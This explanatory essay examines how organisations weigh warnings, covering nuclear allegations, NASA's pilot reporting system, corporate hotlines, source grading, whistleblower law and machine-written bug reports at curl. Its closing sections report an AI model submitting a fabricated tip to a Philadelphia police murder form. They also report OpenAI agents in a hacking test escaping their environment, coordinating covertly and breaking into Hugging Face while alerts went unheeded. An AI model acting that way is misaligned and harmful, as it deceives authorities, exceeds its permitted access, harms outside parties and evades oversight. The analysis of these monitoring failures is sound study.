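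The numbers at individual plants are too small to calculate a useful rate. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations Substantiated with Regulatory Response*, which runs to June 2026, lists only one or two cases a year for most plants. The agency learns more from the number of allegations made by on-site workers, who may go to the regulator because they have given up on the company. In 2024 that number led it to examine the Saint Lucie plant in Florida, where it confirmed that people in the operations department felt discouraged from raising concerns.

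### A reporting system for pilots' mistakes

The NRC can convene a board for each allegation because it gets only about one per working day. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the FAA, received 408 reports per working day in 2023.

The system exists because a warning didn't reach the pilots who needed it. On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no way to tell pilots at other airlines.

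In 1975, the FAA started a reporting program that asked pilots to describe their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* explains how pilots' mistrust led the FAA to hand the program to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA took over in April 1976.

Pilots also get two kinds of immunity in return for reporting, according to AIN's *NASA Clarifies Its Aviation Safety Reporting System* (2007). Use immunity means that the FAA can't use the report against the person who sent it. Transactional immunity means that if the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it can still record it but won't impose a fine or suspend the license. To qualify for transactional immunity, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the violation must have been inadvertent, the person must have had no other violation in the previous five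 years, and the report must have gone in within ten days. Accidents and crimes get no protection. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, NASA passes reports of accidents to the NTSB and reports of crimes to the FAA and the Justice Department.

Many aviation safety reports come from people with an obvious interest in filing them. A pilot who has strayed from the assigned altitude may file a report mainly to keep a license, and may blame a confusing chart. The FAA acknowledges that some people report to reduce their own culpability, though it says this is becoming less common. Their motives hardly matter for the reporting system's main purpose, because an analyst can check whether the chart is confusing without deciding how much of the mistake was the pilot's fault.

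Two analysts screen each report within five working days. The analysts include experienced pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics, and they can call the sender to clarify something. They also group reports about the same event, so that three accounts of one near miss aren't mistaken for three separate ones. NASA then returns the strip of the form that carries the sender's name, as proof of the report, and destroys the original. After that nobody can identify the sender, even if a new question comes up later.

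If a report describes a hazard that might still exist, NASA sends an alert, without names, to whoever can fix it. A 2023 alert concerned an aircraft holding pattern near Chicago. The pilots' and controllers' charts gave different directions for it, and the FAA arranged a correction. Another, about ramp procedures at Charlotte's airport, turned out to concern a controller who had given a crew the wrong instructions. NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts from 2.3 million reports, or about one for every 280 reports.

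*ASRS Database Online* states that NASA can't confirm the details of the reports and leaves investigation to the authorities that receive them. This is reasonable for a report about a chart, which the FAA can check in minutes. It would be less suitable for an accusation that an airline falsifies its maintenance records, and NASA (2017) lists whistleblowing and adversarial reporting among the uses the system isn't meant for.

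### Why the reports can't be used as rates

The FAA advises against using the two million reports NASA has received to work out how common a problem is or whether it is growing. NASA only receives reports about events that somebody noticed, considered serious and had a reason to report. Suppose that pilots misread a certain chart 1,000 times a year and take a wrong turn on the ground equally often. If 30% of those who misread the chart report it because they fear losing their licenses, but only 3% of those who take a wrong turn do, the database will contain 300 chart errors and 30 wrong turns. Treating these counts as rates would make chart errors seem ten times as common as wrong turns.

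The totals over time are just as misleading. NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019, 65,656 in 2020 and 106,087 in 2023. Reports fell in 2020 because far fewer planes flew during the pandemic, and the later rise doesn't mean that flying became more dangerous.

Details in a report can be wrong even when nobody has a reason to lie. The FAA notes that senior pilots' estimates of how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder data. Fewer than 20% of reports go into the searchable database, because analysts choose which ones deserve a full analysis.

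A single report can still show that a hazard exists, and a hundred can show the different ways it arises. Measuring how often it occurs requires counting events in a way that doesn't depend on who chooses to report them, for example with data from flight recorders. The brake company would face the same problem if it counted complaints about its valve. A rise from 10 to 20 a year could mean that the valve had got worse, that more trains were using it, or that a competitor had started marketing against it.

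NASA admits that nobody knows how many accidents the system has prevented. The system has contributed to some important changes, including the ban on unnecessary cockpit conversation during critical phases of flight. But other people also worked on those changes, and flying became safer for many reasons over the same fifty years.

### Company hotlines

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires public companies in the United States to offer employees a confidential way to report accounting problems. Most use a telephone line or website run by an outside firm. For a long time, researchers knew little about these reports because companies don't publish them.

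Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analyzed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 public companies, using data from NAVEX Global, the largest provider of these systems. Human resources issues such as harassment and discrimination made up 54.9% of the reports, workplace safety 8.1%, and accounting, which the law was written to address, only 0.7%. For privacy reasons, the researchers couldn't read the text of the reports, so they relied on categories and on the companies' own records of how each case ended.

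The study found that companies with more reports went on to have fewer lawsuits and lower government fines. An earlier account of the research, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (Stubben and Welch, 2018), reports that a company whose hotline use was one standard deviation higher had 3.9% fewer lawsuits and 8.9% lower settlements in the following year. NAVEX's *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies* reports 6.9% fewer lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlements over three years.

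The researchers' explanation is that hotlines let managers deal with problems before they become expensive. This is plausible, and it fits what compliance officers told them about many executives having a "goal" of zero reports, which a company can reach by not telling employees that the hotline exists.

But the same figures could appear even if hotlines prevented nothing. Suppose 10% of well-run companies and 30% of badly run ones face a lawsuit in a given year, whatever they do with their hotlines. Suppose also that well-run companies are more likely to encourage people to use the hotline.

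| | Hotline in active use | Hotline neglected |
|---|---|---|
| Well-run companies | 80, with 8 lawsuits | 20, with 2 lawsuits |
| Badly run companies | 20, with 6 lawsuits | 80, with 24 lawsuits |
| Total | 100, with 14 lawsuits | 100, with 26 lawsuits |

The companies with active hotlines have little more than half as many lawsuits, although the hotline had no effect on any of them.

This is plausible. Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines a Clear Return on Investment* quotes the two researchers as saying that companies with weak governance, weak internal controls or signs of manipulated earnings use their hotlines less. Those companies would probably attract more lawsuits anyway. The researchers adjusted for the differences they could measure, but nobody has a good measure of whether executives want to hear bad news, so the study doesn't fully support the magazine's headline.

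A company with many factories could learn more by promoting its hotline at a random selection of them first, then comparing their injuries and defects with those at the other factories. Even a convincing result about lawsuits would mostly concern employment disputes, so it wouldn't show that hotlines catch physical defects such as cracked seals. The study does give some reason to doubt that a large number of hotline reports is a sign of a bad company.

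That conclusion can be consistent with the NRC's habit of treating many allegations as a bad sign, because the hotline study counts warnings that stayed inside the company and the NRC counts those that went outside. A company where people trust the hotline should have more internal warnings and fewer external ones.

### When hearsay does better than eyewitnesses

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* (2019) reported that, across two million hotline reports, managers were 47.7% more likely to substantiate second-hand reports than first-hand ones. Harvard Business Review's *Leaders Find Hearsay More Credible Than Firsthand Reports* (2025), also drawing on two million reports, describes the difference as nearly twofold. The size evidently depends on how the comparison is made, but the direction is the same. Yet most people think a witness is better than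 someone who merely heard about an event, and the inspector general of the US intelligence agencies used to tell employees that the office couldn't forward an urgent complaint based on second-hand knowledge. The office had changed that wording by late 2019.

This may be because second-hand reports are more accurate, since people don't bother to pass on a story they think is nonsense, or because managers believe them more easily. In experiments reported in *Not just hearsay and rumor*, Stubben, Burris and colleagues (2024) found that managers suspected first-hand reporters of acting in their own interest, but assumed that a concern would reach them through a third person only if it was legitimate.

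The experiments don't show that managers are wrong to think so. But if managers doubt people who report their own mistreatment, they may look less hard for evidence or demand more of it. This bias would lower the substantiation rate even if every report were true, as it would when a company investigates itself.

Discounting a report because the reporter has a stake in it could do serious harm, because the person with the best evidence often has the most at stake. A technician who nearly lost a hand to a faulty press is both the best witness and an interested party. A friend who reports the accident instead has less to gain but can't say which guard was loose.

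In NAVEX's yearly figures, companies substantiate somewhat under half of all reports, and they substantiate named reports more often than anonymous ones. Some of this gap is probably due to false reports by people who feel protected by anonymity. Some must come from cases where the investigator had no one to ask follow-up questions. Experiments suggest that distrust of anonymous reporters also contributes. The substantiation rate doesn't show how much each cause contributes, so it isn't a good reason to give anonymous reports the lowest priority.

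### Grading the source and the content separately

A manager who doubts the technician is confusing how far to trust the person with how likely the story is to be true. Intelligence services have tried to grade the two separately since the Second World War, using a system often called the Admiralty code after the British naval department where it began. NATO countries use a version of it.

| Source | Meaning | Content | Meaning |
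|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability can't be judged | 6 | Truth can't be judged |

In the Admiralty grading system, F means that a source's reliability can't yet be judged, and 6 means that the truth of a claim can't yet be judged. Neither is the worst grade, and both are appropriate for a first email from a stranger.

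The brake company could grade its two warnings this way. The competitor might get a D because it complains about most sound valves. Its claim about the rubber's rating gets a 1 because the company's own purchase records confirm it, while its claim that the seal cracks in the cold gets a 3 until somebody runs the test. The trusted colleague gets a B, but the warning, "doesn't feel right," gets a 6. Based on these grades, the company can test the D3 claim in a cold chamber and talk to the colleague about the B6 warning.

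In practice, people find it hard to keep the two grades apart. A 1968 US Army study by Baker, McKendry and Mace found that most reports received matching grades, such as B2. Some matching is natural because good sources tend to provide good information, but the second grade adds little if it nearly always follows from the first.

In *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy* (2023), the psychologist David Mandel and his colleagues studied how analysts use the grades. They ran two experiments, with 25 and 27 professional intelligence analysts. The analysts estimated the probability that information was accurate for each of the 36 combinations of letter and number. Some combinations appeared twice, to check whether the same analyst would give the same answer again.

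The analysts responded to both grades. They seemed to sort each scale into a good group (the top three grades) and a bad group (the fourth and fifth), with "can't be judged" in between. Analysts agreed with each other fairly well when the letter and the number were similarly good or bad. The more the two grades conflicted, the less the analysts agreed, and the less consistent each analyst was when the same combination came up again.

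This result is awkward because the two scales are meant for cases where the grades conflict, such as an unreliable source whose claim checks out or a reliable source with an improbable story. Those are the cases in which readers are least sure what the grades mean. When the grades agree, as in a B2 report, a single grade would do. The experiments were small, and the analysts saw only the grades. They might agree more if they had an actual report, because they could judge the content for themselves.

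Daniel Irwin and Mandel argue in *Improving Information Evaluation for Intelligence Production* (2019) that the usual standards treat reliability as a fixed quality of a source, when it can vary by subject. The competitor's engineers, for example, may be very reliable about rubber but not about the brake company's finances. "Confirmed by other sources" is also weaker evidence than it sounds if those sources all read the same nine pages.

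British police use a shorter scheme that avoids some of this. An officer records whether the source knew the information directly, indirectly with corroboration, or only indirectly, rather than judging whether the report is "probably true". Two officers should agree on this more easily than on the difference between "probably" and "possibly", but the answer is less informative because an eyewitness can lie.

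Another option is to have one employee grade the sender and another grade the content without knowing who sent it, so that the first grade can't influence the second. The NRC does something similar when it keeps the source's name from its inspectors. Splitting the grading takes an extra person's time, which a small company may not have.

### Motive and the law

Some laws go further than a grading scale and exclude motive from the decision to protect a whistleblower. The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people from retaliation if they had reasonable grounds to believe, when they reported, that the information was true. Its preamble says that their motives "should be irrelevant" to that protection. The directive also requires companies with 50 or more workers to run an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months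 of the acknowledgment.

Britain eventually adopted a similar rule, but its 1998 law protected only people who reported in good faith. In *Street v Derbyshire Unemployed Workers' Centre* (2004), an employee had accused her manager of fraud and lost her job. The tribunal accepted that she reasonably believed what she said, but ruled against her because she had acted out of personal antagonism toward the manager. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision.

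A 2013 reform removed good faith as a condition of protection, but a tribunal can still cut compensation by up to 25% if the employee acted in bad faith. The employee must also reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest, and the law generally doesn't protect disclosures made to the press for personal gain.

The case for ignoring motive is partly practical. Most people have several motives, and a tribunal has no good way to measure them. A good-faith rule also gives employers a defense that they can help create by treating an employee badly. An employee may report a fault politely, hear nothing, report it again and lose a promotion. By the time a tribunal hears the case, that employee may hate the manager, and the employer can use that as evidence of bad faith.

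One objection is that the rule attracts people who want legal protection. Stubben and Welch mention the worry that underperforming employees who expect to lose their jobs will make frivolous complaints to get it. A company can still legally dismiss someone for poor work, but under the EU directive, once an employee shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that the harm had another cause. This can be expensive for a company with poor personnel records, and a cautious one may keep a bad employee to avoid the dispute. The objection has some force, but it supports keeping better records more than it supports testing motive.

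Another objection is that an employee who wants to hurt a colleague can search for a real but minor violation and report it with full protection. The directive requires penalties for people who knowingly report false information, but not for those who report the truth out of spite. The company should still know about a real violation, and it can respond to a minor one with a minor penalty.

The rule governs only whether a company may punish the sender. It doesn't tell an investigator to believe a sender with a grudge as readily as one without. A company that confuses the decision about punishing the sender with the decision about believing the warning may ignore a warning because its sender is malicious, or act on one because its sender has legal protection.

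These laws are better suited to hostile sources than to vague warnings. They no longer require employees to have good motives, but they do require reasonable grounds. The EU directive covers reasonable suspicions, but only of breaches of certain EU laws. The British law covers dangers to health and safety only if the employee can explain why the belief was reasonable. An engineer with fifteen years' experience who says that a valve "doesn't feel right" might have trouble meeting either test. If the brake company wants to hear that kind of warning, it has to promise protection itself.

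## False, abusive and machine-written reports

A company that promises to protect anyone who reports a concern will receive more reports, including lies, hoaxes, and pages of confidently worded text that a language model wrote and nobody checked. Reviewing these leaves less time for the true reports.

### Hoaxes and grievances on hotlines

*How to address hoax reports to your hotline*, published by the hotline provider NAVEX, describes a recent wave of hoaxes in which several NAVEX customers received reports that differed in their details but repeated the same unusual full name. Such reports are easy to recognize once somebody compares them, but a company that sees only its own reports can't compare them with those sent to other companies.

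In another hoax, in 2021, a researcher sent invented reports to several companies' hotlines, without the companies' permission, to study how they would respond. Investigators spent time on the reports, and several companies paid outside lawyers. NAVEX knows of at least one earlier academic project that did the same. It advises companies to take suspicious reports seriously, reply only through the hotline system, reveal as little as possible, and remove a report once they confirm it is a hoax. Companies should at least count the reports they remove, so that people can learn how common hoaxes are.

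Complaints that employees file to block a dismissal are harder to recognize. Steve Tidwell, who directs threat management in the aerospace and defense sector, describes how they work in Security Management's *Weaponized Compliance*. A manager puts a poor performer on an improvement plan. Within days, the employee anonymously accuses the manager of bullying or discrimination, in vague language with the right legal terms. The company's lawyers advise pausing the plan because continuing it could look like retaliation. The employee keeps the job during the investigation, and other managers learn not to give bad reviews.

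Tidwell gives no figure for how often this happens and says that bad faith is notoriously hard to prove. The substantiation rate doesn't measure this either, because companies' records rarely separate lies from honest mistakes or from true reports with too little evidence. No one seems to have measured the share of hotline reports made in bad faith.

Trocmé and Bala (2005), in *False allegations of abuse and neglect when parents separate*, analyzed 7,672 Canadian child protection investigations. Caseworkers left more than a third of the cases unsubstantiated, but they judged only 4% of all cases to be deliberate fabrications, which is at most about one in eight of the unsubstantiated ones. When parents were fighting over custody or access, the share of fabrications rose to 12%. Caseworkers can misjudge people's intentions, and a family dispute is very different from a complaint about a factory.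 Still, the figures show that treating every unsubstantiated report as a lie can be very wrong, even among people with a strong motive to lie.

Tidwell wants companies to sort complaints before investigating them. His scheme marks a complaint down if it is vague, rests on hearsay or comes right after a bad review, and he calls timing the most reliable sign. Suppose 10 of 100 complaints are in bad faith, and 9 of those arrive within three days of a bad review. Suppose 18 of the 90 honest complaints also arrive that soon, because the review was retaliation or because it exhausted the employee's patience. Then 27 complaints have suspicious timing, and two-thirds of them are honest.

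Tidwell would also give less weight to reports from people who are leaving. For safety reports this seems backwards, because people who are leaving have less reason to fear the boss. Ed Pierson had already retired when he wrote to Boeing's board.

His most useful proposal is for managers to document poor performance as it happens and notify the personnel department before giving a bad review. If a complaint arrives afterwards, nobody has to guess at motives. The company can show that it had already planned the review and continue with the improvement plan while somebody investigates the complaint. An employee would gain little from a false complaint, and a true one would still be investigated. The personnel department would have to check the manager's reasons, though, since a manager who expects a complaint could file a notice first.

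### Making the reporter prove it

Many software companies invite strangers to look for security flaws and pay for valid reports, an arrangement called a bug bounty. The strangers may include people the company would otherwise regard as attackers, but the company doesn't have to trust them, because a reporter can send a short program or a set of inputs that triggers the flaw. If the software crashes when the company runs this on its own copy, the fault is real no matter who reported it.

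Requiring a working demonstration with every report moves much of the work of proof to the reporter. Somebody who has invented a flaw can't build such a demonstration. Suppose a project gets 100 reports, 10 of them about real security flaws, and needs four hours to check each written claim. It spends 400 hours, or 40 for each real flaw. Now suppose every report must include a demonstration that takes 15 minutes to run, and 20 of the demonstrations work, including those for all 10 real flaws. The project spends 25 hours running the demonstrations and 80 hours studying the 20 that worked, or about 10 hours for each real flaw.

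The recipient has to run the demonstration, because a description of a successful test is just another unverified claim. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who founded the free software project curl, analyzes a machine-written report that included a debugging session, a crash and the contents of the processor's registers. All of it was made up, and the function that supposedly contained the flaw didn't exist. US financial regulators made a similar mistake in 1992, when they got a securities depository's records from Bernard Madoff instead of from the depository.

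Even a working demonstration shows only that something goes wrong. A person still has to decide whether the fault is a security problem, because a crash that users can cause only on their own computers may harm nobody else.

### The flood at curl

Programs use curl to transfer data over the internet, and Stenberg estimates it has about 30 billion installations. Its bug bounty turned up about 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000, according to The Stack.

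In September 2025 the curl project was getting three or four security reports a week. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how seven experienced maintainers handled them. Somebody usually replied within an hour. Several people might then spend hours or days on a report, and most reports turned out not to describe a security problem.

By then, language models had made it easy to write a convincing report of a problem that didn't exist. LWN, a news site for free-software developers, lists what Stenberg tried. He made reporters declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports and left HackerOne, the platform that had handled them. Stenberg (2026) admits in *curl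 security moves again* that leaving the platform was a mistake, and curl returned on March 1, still without rewards.

The number of reports then doubled, but the share that curl confirmed as vulnerabilities recovered to about 15 or 16%, according to *High-Quality Chaos*, daily.dev's summary of a post by Stenberg. In May he announced that Mythos, an Anthropic model, had found a vulnerability in curl. More researchers ran their tools on the project, and one release had a record 18 published vulnerabilities. AISLE (2026), a company that sells an AI security tool, says it found six of curl's new vulnerabilities, including the oldest ever reported in the software.

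Ending the payments may have driven away people hoping for easy money. But maintainers of dozens of other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, noticed the same trend toward good AI-assisted reports, so better models are probably a large part of the explanation.

### Rejecting a report for how it was written

People who object to AI often tell Stenberg to ignore any report written with AI help. For a time, that might have seemed a reasonable shortcut. Suppose 10% of reports were valid, and 60% of the invalid ones but only 20% of the valid ones sounded machine-written. That style would then have a likelihood ratio of one-third, lowering a report's chance of being valid from 10% to about 4%.

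Even then the rule would have discarded good reports. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* says that when the bounty ended, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. By October 2026 the style was no evidence that a report was false. Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring and that every one of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI to some extent, so the likelihood ratio was 1. A maintainer who followed the rule would have thrown out every report, including those on the 13 confirmed vulnerabilities that curl was dealing with that month.

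The remaining problem is volume. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* mentions about ten new reports a day. If each takes three hours, each member of a seven-person team has to spend more than four hours a day on them. Good reports also take longer to assess than bad ones. Producing a demonstration used to be the hard part of reporting, but an AI tool can now do it after a prompt or two, so it no longer limits how many reports people send.

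The hardest remaining job is deciding which faults matter. In late October, curl joined a program in which Anthropic scans important free software for security flaws. On November 5, the project received one email disclosing 45 flaws. Stenberg (2026) gives the team's verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

| What curl's maintainers decided | Reports |
|---|---|
| A vulnerability | 5 |
| An ordinary bug | 36 |
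| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. That percentage depends partly on curl's definition, because the project had recently raised its threshold for the lowest severity grade. The one report that was completely wrong suggested a fix that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Many of the other problems had never affected any user. Two weeks later the team still had 11 problems left to fix, and Stenberg was thinking of reconsidering curl's participation if the findings stayed so trivial.

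As of late 2026, curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* no longer offers rewards, but the project still takes reports of serious flaws through HackerOne, a large bounty platform. Since October 26, it has handled flaws of low and medium severity in public, so that anyone can help assess and fix them. It also publishes every report, valid or not, after dealing with it. In the policy, curl asks people to explain the problem briefly "in your own human voice". This is a sensible request, but failing to follow it would be a poor reason to reject a report.

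### The tip to the Philadelphia police

Software can also submit false reports without being told to. In July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On July 18, the model submitted a form there that began "I may have information regarding this case" and claimed that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page.

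Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but hadn't ruled out submitting forms. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on October 7. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact.

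The police found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam. It had never reached the homicide investigators, so the sorting worked in this case. But officials didn't explain why the tip was marked as spam, and a real witness could easily have written the same sentences. If the filter removes vague tips from strangers, it probably removes some true ones too.

### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

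False alarms waste time, and they might also make people ignore the next true warning. The best evidence again comes from US tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms. Because the share varies from place to place, researchers can compare how people fare where false alarms are more or less common.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) analyzed tornado records up to 2004. Holding other factors constant, they found that a tornado's expected deaths were 12 to 29% higher and its expected injuries 14 to 32% higher where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. They estimated that the weather service couldn't have reduced casualties by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes. They counted casualties but didn't observe whether people had taken shelter.

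In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed 804 residents of counties that had just had tornado warnings, within a month of each event. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. But the actual share of false alarms in a county didn't predict how common its residents thought false alarms were. People may learn from experience without being able to estimate the false alarm rate, or counties with more false alarms may differ in some other way that affects behavior.

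A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect in four surveys with about 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States. A county's actual share of false alarms predicted neither what people believed about false alarms nor whether they took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. The average share of false alarms was about 87%, and roughly 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning in five years had been false. With so few accurate warnings anywhere, the surveys may have had trouble detecting an effect. Lim and colleagues also cite an experiment in which fewer false alarms didn't significantly improve how well people followed winter weather warnings.

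The cry-wolf effect is probably real in some settings, but it's far from universal. The casualty figures and the survey of real behavior are hard to dismiss, but most earlier research on hurricanes and floods found no such effect. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *false alarms and near misses* (2023) suggests that agencies can reduce skepticism by being transparent, and Trainor and colleagues point out that the weather service has no formal way of telling people that a warning was false, or why.

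An organization can also reasonably pay somewhat less attention to warnings when more of them are false. If 5% of a brake company's warnings are true and strangers then double the total by sending false ones, only 2.5% are true. But warnings from the company's own engineers are as likely to be true as before, so the company should keep a separate record for each channel instead of applying the lower figure to everyone.

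### What each filter keeps out

Filters differ less in how many bad reports they stop than in which good ones they stop as well.

| Filter | Bad reports it stops | True warnings it would also stop |
|---|---|---|
| A demonstration the recipient can run | Invented faults | Vague warnings, and dangers nobody can safely demonstrate |
| A deposit, lost if the report is rejected | Cheap guesses sent in bulk | Reports from people with little money or no reward to gain |
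| A reputation score | Repeat offenders who keep the same account | Reports from first-time witnesses and anonymous staff |
| Penalties for false reports | Lies from people with something to lose | Reports from honest people who aren't sure |
| Writing style | Careless machine-written reports, for a time | Valid reports that a machine helped to write |
| Suspicious timing | Complaints meant to block a dismissal | Complaints from staff who have just suffered retaliation |

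Demonstrations work well in software because anyone can copy a program and crash it without hurting anybody. Roger Boisjoly couldn't do that with a space shuttle, and Columbia's engineers needed managers' help to get the pictures that would have shown they were right. Requiring a demonstration before anyone looks at a warning would have excluded all of their warnings. The brake company's competitor could meet that requirement by sending a cracked seal and the temperature at which it cracked.

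A deposit works through the reporter's expected gain. Suppose a valid report earns a reward R, a rejected one costs the reporter a deposit D, and an AI tool writes the report for almost nothing. If p is the chance that the company accepts the report, sending it pays when p × R is larger than (1 − p) × D, which means:

p > D ÷ (R + D)

With a reward of $1,000 and no deposit, even a one-in-a-thousand guess is worth sending. A $50 deposit makes reports with less than about a 4.8% chance of acceptance unprofitable to send. But that threshold depends on the reporter's gains and losses, not on how much harm the fault could do. In the brake example, a cheap test was worth running at any chance of danger above 1.1%. If there is no reward, as at curl now, a deposit discourages even people who are nearly certain, unless they care enough about the problem to risk the money.

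People can escape a bad reputation score by changing their names, as curl's bans showed. Short sellers who publish under pseudonyms seem to do the same. A company can defend itself by giving new accounts the lowest priority, but this also lowers the priority of reports from most people who notice a serious danger at work, because they will report one only once or twice in their lives and their accounts will always be new.

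Penalties seem fairer because they are aimed at liars, but lying is hard to prove. A company that punishes only proven lies will rarely punish anyone. If it punishes every report that turns out to be wrong, people will speak up only when they are certain, and by then it may be too late to fix the problem. The curl project once warned that it would "ban you and ridicule you in public" for wasting its time. Such a threat may be tolerable against strangers looking for money, but in a factory it would first silence uneasy colleagues.

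These filters do less damage when a company uses them to decide what to read first rather than what to throw away. The company can then check a random sample of the lowest-ranked reports to see what it is missing. The sample has to be fairly large. If an investigator checks 50 of 1,000 low-ranked reports and finds none that are true, as many as 6%, or about 60 reports, could still be true.

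## Warnings from inside AI companies

The curl team can check most warnings about its software because anyone can download and run it. Hardly anyone outside an AI company can examine its unreleased models, so warnings about them come mostly from employees. In 2026 many came from employees of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and some from its competitor Anthropic.

### What people at OpenAI noticed before July

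In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own using software tools. Without being told to, some of them left the closed environment OpenAI had built for the test and, between July 11 and 13, broke into parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, to look for the answers.

Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to go as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The newspaper saw the messages from the employees, whom it didn't name, but the claim that OpenAI then added no safeguards rests on their word.

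The later signs are better documented, because OpenAI described them in a technical report on August 26.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to | The report mentions no decision |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in a hacking test that were using a message board and moving through the network | On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
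| July 5 | After a system failed, responders found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of it | They took the system offline and fixed the flaws they had found, and hacking tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 and 20 | Another alert led responders to evidence that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face | They stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, without knowing who was behind it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's own data. OpenAI publicly took responsibility on July 21.

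All four rows of the table are based on OpenAI's account of its own failure. A company has little reason to claim falsely that it missed warning signs, so these admissions are probably reliable. They are weaker evidence about whether anyone noticed other signs.

### Why the signs didn't stop the tests

OpenAI wrote that "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further. An earlier response might not have prevented anything, since OpenAI responded on July 5 and its agents had found another way onto the internet by July 8.

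Some of what happened can fairly be excused because the risk was clear only in hindsight. Nobody in May could have known that an agent leaving notes for other agents would lead to a break-in at another company. It's also unclear how many similar alerts responders had investigated and found harmless. If there were hundreds, letting one more test continue would look more reasonable.

The defense is weaker for June 27, because the responders had already worked out what the agents were doing. They needed only to judge whether it was worth a pause, and the events of July give a rough idea of the price. When OpenAI took the system offline on July 5, hacking tests resumed two days later. Suppose that a break-in costs OpenAI 60 days of work on the model, leaving aside the harm to the victim. The threshold for pausing is then:

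2 ÷ (2 + 60) = about 3%

The 60-day figure is a guess, but a plausible one, since OpenAI stopped all training of the model on July 25. Staff who had just watched agents move through a network the agents weren't supposed to explore would have had trouble showing that the danger was below 3%. But the default was to continue, so anyone who wanted to stop had to make the case for it, as on the night before the Challenger launch.

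A pause would have helped only if people had used it to find out what the agents were doing. One team at OpenAI knew in late May that the company's models were reaching the internet, which is more accurate than The Next Web's statement that OpenAI "knew in late May." According to OpenAI, in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered. One group of employees had seen the board about six weeks earlier, and another had seen it more than a week earlier. The leaders repaired the software flaws without knowing that the agents were working together.

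This was mostly a failure to pass warnings on. The warnings came from colleagues and the company's own monitoring tool, so nobody had to overcome distrust of a rival or an angry former employee. If the May observation had gone into a shared record, the people who handled the June alert could have seen that it wasn't the first warning.

The two employees who complained about monitoring seem to have been right about the gap. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed, which reads the reasoning that models write out as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But someone still has to act on an alert, and the test continued on June 27 even though the alert tool worked.

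They were vague about the danger and predicted no particular accident, but they were specific about what was missing. OpenAI could have checked their warning without waiting for an accident, for example by having someone imitate a misbehaving agent during a test and seeing how long it took anyone to notice and who heard about it.

### OpenAI's answer

An OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Times that the company takes every security report or concern seriously and has internal channels for them. He also said that the company needed to improve faster and had slowed some of its AI development. 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese account of the Times report, gives his reply at length. The reply is general and neither confirms nor disputes the exchange with the executives.

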